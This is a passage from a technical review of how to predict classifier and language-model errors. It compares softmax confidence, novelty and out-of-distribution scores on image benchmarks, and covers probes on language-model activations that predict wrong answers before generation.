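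Franc and colleagues illustrate the rule with synthetic data, in which a narrow cluster of OOD inputs sits in the middle of one of three familiar classes. They required each method to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. All the methods used the same classifier:

| Score | AUROC for OOD inputs | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
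| Error probability only | 0.76 | could not meet the limits |
| Error probability + 0.2 × density ratio | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Error probability + tuned multiple of density ratio | 0.88 | 13.3% |

Of the three methods that met the limits, the density ratio alone had the highest error rate, even though it tied for the best AUROC.

The true density ratio is unknown in a real system, so the system has to use a novelty score instead. Franc and colleagues combined softmax confidence with nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. At 80% coverage, the combination misclassified 0.652% of accepted familiar images, compared with 0.676% for softmax confidence alone and 0.665% for distance alone. Its advantage over softmax confidence was about two images on this measure, but larger in detecting OOD images, where its AUROC was 0.896 compared with 0.871. Distance alone also reached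 0.896.

### SIRC and other practical combinations

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why a better OOD detector can be worse for deciding when to abstain. The usual OOD test groups familiar images the network misclassifies with those it classifies correctly, so a detector can do better on the test by giving the two more similar scores. In their experiments, the energy score, which is computed from the logits, beat softmax confidence at separating OOD images from familiar ones, but was no better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones and was worse at finding mistakes.

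Their own method, SIRC, keeps softmax confidence as the main score and adds a second score *S* that tends to be lower for OOD inputs, such as the length of the feature vector. With signs reversed so that higher means more suspicious, the combined score is

(1 − confidence) × (1 + exp(−(*S* − *a*)/*σ*))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *S* on familiar data and *a* is three standard deviations below its mean. Setting these values takes no OOD examples. For an input with an average *S*, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking of familiar inputs hardly changes. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and about 21 at six.

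However, multiplying has a drawback when the network is very confident. An input with 99.99% confidence and an *S* six standard deviations below the mean scores 0.002, while an ordinary input with 99% confidence scores 0.0105, so SIRC would reject the ordinary one first. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule adds its two terms, so SIRC is not optimal in general.

They compared SIRC with an additive rule on an ImageNet classifier, using two novelty scores. One was the length of the feature vector, and the other was its residual, the part outside the main directions of the familiar data. They measured the area under a risk curve that counts an accepted OOD input as three times as costly as an error on a familiar one. Lower is better:

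| Method | Faces | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with length | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| Additive rule with length | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.333 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Additive rule with residual | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.378 |

The additive rule with the residual was the best method on five of eight OOD datasets, including faces, but worse than softmax confidence on the other three. With feature length, the additive rule was worse than softmax confidence on all eight, while SIRC stayed within 0.012 of softmax confidence. But on CIFAR-100, the additive rule with feature length beat SIRC with the same score in every test. The additive rule therefore seems better when the novelty score works well for the inputs the system receives, and SIRC is safer when designers can't check this.

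A system can also keep the two scores separate and give each its own threshold. Li and colleagues, who count every accepted OOD input as an error, found that using an OOD score alongside softmax confidence helped clearly on far OOD inputs but only slightly on near ones. They used the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test data, so two scores could never do worse than one. A real system can't choose its thresholds this way, so it would probably gain less.

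If both were set at 0.1, separate thresholds would accept the input with terms of 0.04 and 0.081, although the optimal rule rejects it. But separate thresholds show why the system rejected a case, which can help it choose what to do next. For example, a hospital might send a familiar but difficult scan to a stronger model, and a scan from an unknown machine to a person.

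## How well novelty scores predict errors in image classifiers

Rejecting unfamiliar images prevents errors only if the classifier tends to get those images wrong. Most benchmarks for novelty detectors don't measure this. They mix a classifier's usual test images with images from another dataset and score a detector on how well it tells the two sources apart, regardless of whether the classifier labels the images correctly.

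### Source labels and error labels

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Users might give it a meerkat, a house number, or an ape of a breed that was missing from the training data. It is bound to misclassify the meerkat and the house number, but it may well classify the ape correctly. The benchmark's designers have to decide whether the new breed counts as an outlier, a choice that Jaeger and colleagues call highly subjective. If it does count, the benchmark penalises a detector for accepting a correct answer. The benchmark also rewards a detector for accepting a photograph of a bear that the classifier labels as an ape, because the photograph comes from the same source as the training data.

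The new breed is an example of covariate shift, in which the images change but still belong to one of the classifier's classes. The meerkat and the house number are examples of new-class shift.

Researchers still use covariate shifts to test novelty detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores its detector partly on how well it separates ImageNet photographs from the images in ImageNet-C, which are the same photographs with blur, noise or other corruptions added, and ImageNet-R, which are drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A detector with a perfect score would reject every ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R image, even if an ImageNet classifier labeled them all correctly.

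Another protocol, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls full-spectrum detection, counts corrupted images of familiar classes as familiar. It no longer penalises a detector for accepting a blurred image of a cat that the classifier labels correctly, but it also rewards the detector for accepting one that the classifier labels as a dog.

### What a perfect novelty detector would catch

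Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew the source of every image. Their 27 test sets mixed familiar images with images that were from new classes, altered by covariate shifts such as blur, or altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They ran each test on two networks.

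In tests with new classes, the networks misclassified every image that the perfect detector rejected. The detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these tests, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. In tests with covariate shifts or attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the network's accuracy. Suppose a detector gives every unfamiliar image a score of 1 and every familiar image a score of 0. Let *t* be the share of the network's errors that fall on unfamiliar images, and *f* the share of its correct answers that do. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for detecting errors is

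½(1 + *t* − *f*)

Guérin and colleagues' classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, a perfect novelty detector would do as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Classifier's accuracy on them | Detector's AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly brightened | 80.4% | 0.65 |
| More brightened | 55.2% | 0.75 |
| Most brightened | 37.9% | 0.81 |
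| New classes | 0% | 0.97 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have an AUROC of 1 in every row. The share of errors it caught would also depend on how many of the images were unfamiliar. If 1% of the images came from new classes, it would catch 14% of the errors, because the other 86% would be on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking at detecting unfamiliar images was a poor guide to their ranking at catching errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the familiar features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such clear lead at detecting unfamiliar images.

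Leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong improved this detector, since these tended to be outliers that made the boxes too large. It then caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and 68% of its alarms were still correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such detectors to vision-based landing, adopts the distinction and calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

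### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues' own benchmark, FD-Shifts, brought together methods that researchers had developed in separate fields and rarely compared. It scores them all by AURC, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all thresholds. The methods included:

- scores computed from the classifier's output, such as softmax confidence, entropy and the largest logit
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off
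- ConfidNet, the error predictor that estimates the probability of the true class
- two methods that train the classifier to produce a confidence score of its own
- the Mahalanobis distance, measured on the features of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

The tests covered six datasets, including tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras. They used familiar images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and images from unseen subclasses and new classes. Jaeger and colleagues also treated a new hospital or camera location as a subclass shift. In the new-class tests, they left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong so these wouldn't obscure how well a method detected new classes.

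For the vision transformer, the AURC multiplied by 1,000 was as follows (lower is better):

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Wildlife cameras, familiar | 86.1 | 188 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 70.6 | 170 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
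| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers, unseen digits | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife cameras, new species | 267 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence on all six familiar test sets and under every covariate shift. It usually did better on new classes, but not on new species in the wildlife photographs.

ConfidNet's results were mixed. With ordinary convolutional networks, it beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, scoring 5.3 against 5.6 on familiar images and 88.8 against 93.0 on corrupted ones (lower is better). It also did better on tissue slides, though results there varied a lot between training runs. But it was slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and much worse on familiar wildlife photographs, scoring 143 against 62. Softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout beat ConfidNet on familiar images from both CIFAR datasets, partly because dropout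 made the classifier more accurate.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across a realistic range of failures. Other methods did better on individual tests, but not consistently.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier studies may have underestimated how well softmax confidence predicts errors, because of rounding. With two classes, logit gaps of 20 and 30 both give a confidence of exactly 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for errors was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit ones. A novelty score could therefore appear to beat softmax confidence just because rounding had erased differences between the confidence scores. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their benchmark.

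### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, from microscope images to chest X-rays. They looked only at errors on the kinds of images the networks were trained on. No score consistently beat softmax confidence, and this held when they repeated much of the comparison with two other network architectures.

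Bernhardt and colleagues measured AUROC to judge the scores separately from the classifier's accuracy, whereas Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC to include accuracy. The two studies reached the same conclusion, so it probably doesn't depend on the measure. Ensembles show how the measures differ, because they made the classifiers more accurate but didn't consistently rank their errors better.

One of the nine scores, TrustScore, differs from most novelty scores in what it measures. It divides the distance in feature space to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "cat", the nearest cat is 2 away, and the nearest image of any other class is a dog 6 away, the score is 3. TrustScore worked well on some datasets but did much worse than softmax confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes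 were less clearly separated in feature space.

Softmax confidence was also far from sufficient. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but a threshold that flagged 20% of correct answers still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

A later study tested unfamiliar medical images directly. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested 16 detectors on images that did contain rulers or annotations. These objects say nothing about the disease, so the images still had right answers. For one of the two networks, a ResNet-18, the AUROCs were:

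| Score | Rulers | Errors on skin images | Annotations | Errors on breast images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the artefacts but worse at finding the errors, though the difference was small for skin images. The other network showed the same pattern. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used the distance to filter images, the accepted answers were sometimes less accurate than the full set.

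They also removed the artefacts by hand from all 478 images and compared the classifier's answers before and after. Some artefacts made the classifier more confident, and some answers were correct only because the artefact was there. Filtering by softmax confidence increased the share of such answers among the accepted images with artefacts.

One objection to scoring detectors purely by errors is that an error label counts an answer as a success even if a ruler happened to push the classifier towards the right diagnosis. The same ruler could push it towards a wrong diagnosis in the next patient, so a hospital might reasonably want to know about the ruler in both cases. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both kinds of score, and found that doing so gave the most trustworthy answers but rejected more images.

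### Shifted photographs and large pretrained networks

More recent networks have not closed the gap. In October 2026, Shin and Kim tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted images, renditions, and natural photographs chosen because classifiers find them hard. All the images belonged to ImageNet classes, and the scores had to separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROCs for three of the networks were:

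| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

Mahalanobis++, one of the best scores for detecting far out-of-distribution (OOD) images, did worse than chance at detecting errors by the vision transformer ViT-B/16. TrustScore was more stable, probably because it depends on which class the network predicted. An image can have familiar features and still be a poor match for the predicted class.

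Shin and Kim then looked in the features for information that softmax confidence lacks. They found that distances along the directions that separate the classes mostly repeat what softmax confidence measures. Their detector, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image among those that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. It combines this distance with softmax confidence, which gets most of the weight.

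CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence by AUROC in 379 of 385 tests and trailed it by at most 0.0002 in the rest. Its gains were also small, averaging 0.001 for ViT-B/16, 0.005 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.009 for EfficientNet-B4. CANARY can't detect an error when a shifted image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

A less careful combination of scores can make error detection worse. When Gogulapati added a simple feature distance to softmax confidence and entropy, the AUROC for detecting errors on familiar CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.924 to 0.881. Gogulapati fitted the combination on 1,000 images, of which only 76 were misclassified, so there was little data for learning how much weight to give the distance.

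Features from large pretrained networks help detect some shifts more than others. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv2 features were the best for detecting new classes but barely detected corruptions, because DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to them. Features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, were the best for detecting a change in the whole type of image. Missing corruptions might do no harm if the classifier uses the same DINOv2 features and still recognises the corrupted images, but it would matter more if DINOv2 were used to monitor a less robust classifier.

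DINOv2 made little difference to predicting errors. On Shin and Kim's shifted images, softmax confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.852, CANARY reached 0.854, and the best baseline, which combined softmax confidence with feature length, reached 0.855.

### Why unfamiliar images are not always errors

Softmax confidence tends to predict errors better than novelty scores when the classes stay the same, as a simple example shows. Suppose a cat-dog classifier uses two features, each with a variance of 1 within each class. Cats are centred at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0), so only the first feature separates them. An image at (0, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the nearest class, but even the best possible classifier can only guess its label. An image at (1, 3) has a squared distance of 9, but the classifier would give it an 88% probability of being a dog. A detector based on novelty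 would reject the second image first, even though the first is much more likely to be misclassified.

An image's familiarity still helps somewhat to predict errors. An unusual dog is often harder to recognise than a typical one, which may be why Gogulapati's feature distance predicted errors better than chance on familiar images. Novelty scores are more useful under covariate shifts that greatly lower the classifier's accuracy. For example, strong brightening is a better sign of an error than slight brightening, which is only a weak sign.

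Jaziri and colleagues found that a detector's score is a poor guide to the kind of shift. In their tests, flipped photographs and adversarial attacks both scored relatively close to familiar images, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel. An attack is designed to cause an error, but a network may still recognise many flipped photographs, so the same score could correspond to very different chances of error.

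### Images with no right answer

The case for novelty detectors is strongest when a classifier receives images from classes it has no label for. Every answer it gives for these images is wrong, so a detector that rejects the images can't discard a correct answer.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026), Li and colleagues tested systems that had separate thresholds for novelty and confidence. Their test sets mixed familiar images with images from new classes.

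They introduced two measures for such systems. DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. For example, suppose a test has 100 familiar images and 100 from new classes, and the system accepts 75 familiar images that it classified correctly, 5 that it misclassified, and 20 images from new classes. Precision and recall are then both 75%, so F1 is 0.75. The other measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage and averages these rates.

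For an ImageNet classifier, a transformer called DeiT-B, the AURC and DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000 were as follows. ViM is a novelty score that combines the logits with the part of the features outside their main directions:

| Novelty score | Alone, near OOD | Alone, far OOD | With softmax, near OOD | With softmax, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence only) | 241 | 98 | 241 | 98 |
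| Mahalanobis | 252 | 99 | 226 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 261 | 103 | 229 | 79 |
| ViM | 300 | 140 | 232 | 82 |

Softmax confidence was the best single score for near out-of-distribution (OOD) images. For far OOD images, only KL matching did better, with a result of 93, and it also uses the softmax probabilities. The novelty scores were much more useful as a second score. Adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered the result by 21% for far OOD images and by 6% for near ones.

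DS-F1 improved less. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it from 79.05% to 79.26% for far OOD images and by only 0.01 points for near ones. A second score therefore helped more at other levels of coverage than at the best operating point.

A real system would probably gain less, because Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, used some OOD images to tune the scores, and ran tests in which new classes were very common. One near-OOD dataset has 49,000 images, about as many as ImageNet's standard test set. If new classes made up only 1% of a system's inputs, most of its errors would be on images from familiar classes, where a novelty score helps less.

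One result in the study looks like a mistake. DS-AURC was about 680 when ViM served as the confidence score for a CIFAR-100 network, compared with about 200 for softmax confidence. It was also 680 when ViM filled both roles, though it should then have been no higher than 270, the value for ViM alone. The scores may have had the wrong sign, so this result is poor evidence about ViM.

Li and colleagues also developed a training recipe, SURE+, which uses mixed and altered images, a more stable form of optimisation and an average of the network's weights over time. They used it to fine-tune DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, on ImageNet:

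| Training and scores | Accuracy | DS-AURC × 1,000, near OOD | DS-AURC × 1,000, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, softmax confidence only | 86.9% | 168 | 48 |
| Standard, with Mahalanobis | 86.9% | 155 | 40 |
| SURE+, softmax confidence only | 88.5% | 156 | 38 |
| SURE+, with ReAct | 88.5% | 145 | 32 |

Better training helped about as much as adding the Mahalanobis distance, and it also made the classifier more accurate. The best far out-of-distribution (OOD) result of all the combinations came from SURE+ with ReAct, a novelty score that limits unusually large activations before computing the logits. For near OOD images, the lowest figure was 140, from the Mahalanobis distance with PixMix, a recipe that mixes training photographs with other pictures.

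## Predicting a language model's errors before it answers

A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. If a detector could predict from the model's activations on the question that the answer will be wrong, a system could abstain or call a stronger model before generating any of that text. A detector on an image classifier's features can't save this computation, because the classifier computes its features and its answer in a single pass.

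### The last prompt token

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and processes them all in one pass, called the prefill. This produces an activation vector for every token at every layer. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to its input before producing the next. At the end of the prefill, the model has processed the whole question but hasn't written any of the answer.

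Detectors at this stage usually read the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. In most language models, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "What is the capital of Australia?", the vector for "capital" can't reflect the word "Australia", so only the vectors at the end can reflect the full question. The model also uses the last vector to compute its probabilities for the first token of the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adds that reading the vector there avoids contamination from the answer's tokens.

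Softmax confidence is of little use before the model starts its answer. If the answer will begin with "The capital is", the model may give "The" a probability of 99% whether or not it will go on to name the right city. The main alternatives to a pre-answer probe are therefore the confidence a model states when asked and predictors that use only the text of the question.

Models often choose their tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts at one question can produce both right and wrong answers. The activations at the last prompt token are the same in every attempt, so a detector that reads them can estimate how often the model will be right but can't predict which attempts will fail.

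Researchers have worked on such predictions since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained its models to predict whether they would get a question right, without reference to a particular answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method worked satisfactorily but struggled with new kinds of task. In 2024, Ji and colleagues used a model's internal states to estimate the risk that a query would lead to a hallucination, a fluent but false answer.

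### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues wanted to know whether a single direction in feature space separates the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. Their method is about as simple as an error predictor can be:

1. Put many questions to the model and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Average the last-token activations of the questions it got right, *μ*₊, and of those it got wrong, *μ*₋.
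3. Take the difference, *w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, as the correctness direction.
4. Score a new question by how far its activations *h* lie along this direction from the midpoint *μ* of the two averages:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ*w* / ‖*w*‖

For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second feature has no effect because both averages have the same value for it.

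They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model, they chose the best layer and learned the direction using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They then applied the direction unchanged to questions about people's birth years, which countries cities are in, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic, and the school maths problems in GSM8K.

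For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained text-only predictors of each model's errors, using logistic regression or gradient boosting on question embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Predictor | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
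|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, gradient boosting | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, gradient boosting on embeddings beat the correctness direction for every model. On the other factual questions and on arithmetic, the direction did much better on average, but not in every case. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence scored 0.91 on arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for its direction, and a text-only predictor did slightly better than the direction for one Qwen model on medals.

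Learning the direction takes few examples. Training on about 160 questions gave robust results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of about 48,500. Errors are also easier to collect from these models than from an accurate image classifier, because the models got a large share of the questions wrong.

The ranking of questions transferred better than the threshold did. For Ministral 8B, the direction learned from TriviaQA ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the TriviaQA threshold to predict which of these questions the model would answer correctly, accuracy was only 50%. It rose to 77% when they learned both the direction and the threshold from questions about cities. The scores had probably all shifted up or down together, so a system that moves to a new kind of question may need a new threshold even if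 the old direction still works.

On GSM8K, every method was close to guessing. The models themselves solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. Directions learned from GSM8K itself predicted success on its problems with about 66% accuracy, so the activations contain some information about success that the trivia direction doesn't capture. Oddly, the trivia direction worked on simple arithmetic, possibly because a sum like 5 plus 2 can be recalled like a fact, while a GSM8K problem takes several steps.

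The directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly perpendicular to each other and often transferred badly to other datasets. They may have picked up cues specific to one kind of question. Such cues are less useful in TriviaQA because it covers so many topics.

Some models answered "I don't know" without being told to, and the questions where they did so had some of the lowest scores, so the direction could reflect something like confidence. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. But these questions would be easy for almost any model, so the score might reflect only how famous a person is.

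### Maths, code and extended reasoning

Success in maths may be predictable despite the failure on GSM8K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes directly on records of success and failure in maths and programming. They also chose which of the prompt's last few tokens to probe. In chat systems, these tokens are markers that follow the user's question.

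On maths problems, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85 for Qwen models answering without extended reasoning. Predictors based on word frequencies reached 0.63 to 0.72. But for the weakest model, when it gave a single answer, question length alone did better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.68.

They also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high. It attempted each problem five times, and its most common answer counted. As the effort increased, the answers improved but became harder to predict:

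| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | Linear probe | Small neural network | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the activations still contain the information at high effort but that a linear probe has more trouble extracting it, since the small neural network did better there. But the text-only predictors also got worse, even though the text of the problems stayed the same. The remaining errors may therefore depend less on the question and more on what happens during the reasoning, which no pre-answer detector can observe.

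The exact AUROCs are also uncertain. They are averages over three datasets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so that dataset's AUROC depends on how the probe ranked two errors. The decline itself seems real, because it also appeared on nearly 3,000 problems from a school maths competition. There, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

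The competition problems also had difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, better than they predicted the model's own success. Yet a probe trained on the model's success predicted which problems the model would fail better than one trained on the human ratings. At higher effort, gpt-oss-20b increasingly wrote its longest reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could reliably solve them.

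A system can use such predictions to choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and sent each problem to the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − *λ* × cost

where *λ* sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1, a strong one costs 1, and *λ* is 0.1. If their predicted chances on an easy problem are 90% and 95%, the values are 0.89 and 0.85, so the cheap model gets the problem. If the chances on a hard problem are 30% and 80%, the values are 0.29 and 0.70, so the strong model gets it. Having a probe for every model supplies the replacement's chance of error, which a detector on the base network alone can't estimate.

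On the MATH benchmark, using the probes to choose a model matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort and cost about 70% less. On AIME 2025, it matched the best model's 93.3% for about a third less. On GSM8K, it chose a small maths model that was as accurate as the most expensive option at about a seventh of the price. Sending every problem to that small model would have worked as well, so the probes were not essential there.

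### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A pre-answer probe can only estimate how hard a question is, because the activations at the last prompt token are the same for every attempt at it. The difficulty might be specific to one model, for instance because its training data left out a certain city, or obvious to any reader, as with a very long problem. Detecting the difficulty would require the model's own activations, and would count as a kind of self-knowledge, only if the difficulty were specific to that model.

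The simplest check is to remove the effect of an obvious property of the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) did this for prompt length. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs by running tests, and passed 40% on its first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which tasks the model would pass. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

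Di Cicco then predicted each of the 2,560 features from prompt length and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842, so the probe was measuring much more than length.

Length is only one sign of difficulty, however. LiveCodeBench tasks are also labelled easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not control for these tiers. Suppose a third of the tasks fell in each tier and the model passed 80% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. A score based only on the tier would then have an AUROC of 0.85. Most of the probe's performance could therefore have come from recognising how hard a task would be for any model of this size.

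Lugoloobi and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench and compared their probes with predictions based on word frequencies. For the three smaller models, the probes scored 0.81 to 0.91 and the word-frequency predictions scored 0.83 to 0.86. Much of what the probes detected on these tasks may therefore be available from the text.

Kazei compared probes with several text-only predictors, which used features such as word frequencies, length and the year a question mentions. The year matters because a model can't have learned about events that happened after its training data ends. If a test mixes well-known facts with recent events, a probe can score well just by detecting which questions are recent. Kazei therefore wrote a benchmark that also includes obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968.

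On this benchmark, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best text-only predictor, a margin within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on TriviaQA and another set of factual questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a larger Qwen model changed the margin by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no similar step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. This training may have created the signal.

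A probe appears to add more when it is compared with a weaker text-only predictor. Kazei trained text-only predictors on at most a few thousand questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a large embedding model and tens of thousands of questions, and their text-only predictors beat the correctness direction on TriviaQA for every model.

### Probes on another model's activations

A more direct test of self-knowledge compares a language model's activations with another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations for the question, and others used a different model's. If the target's activations contain information about its success that the other model's lack, the probes trained on them should do better.

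The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. On the full test sets, the other models' activations predicted the target model's errors as well as its own activations did in maths, and for two of the three targets on factual questions. In some cases one model's activations were better for predicting every model's errors, which suggests that it represented the question better.

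The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where only one of the two models was right. In these cases, the target's own probe had a significant advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths.

The comparison probably exaggerates this advantage. Where the two models disagree, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed is also a sign that the target model will fail, which misleads the probe trained on those activations. The gap still shows that activations contain information specific to each model, since general difficulty would affect both probes equally.

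The split between facts and maths makes sense because whether a model has stored a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a maths problem is largely visible in the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions also grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, which Ashuach and colleagues take as consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory as it processes the question.

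According to the theory of loss prediction, a detector can improve on a network's own estimate of its error only where that estimate is wrong in a way the detector can recognize. Before answering, most language models' only such estimate is their stated confidence, which was poor in nearly every test. A probe can therefore be useful even if it detects only that a question is hard for models in general, since a user deciding whether to trust an answer may not care why the question is hard. But a predictor that uses only the text may detect that kind of difficulty as well as the probe does, and it needs no access to the model.

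### Comparing two answers to the same question

Once a model has begun reasoning, different attempts at the same question have different activations. A detector that reads the first few words of reasoning can therefore be tested by comparing attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports such a test on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. A probe read the model's activations for the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, in attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

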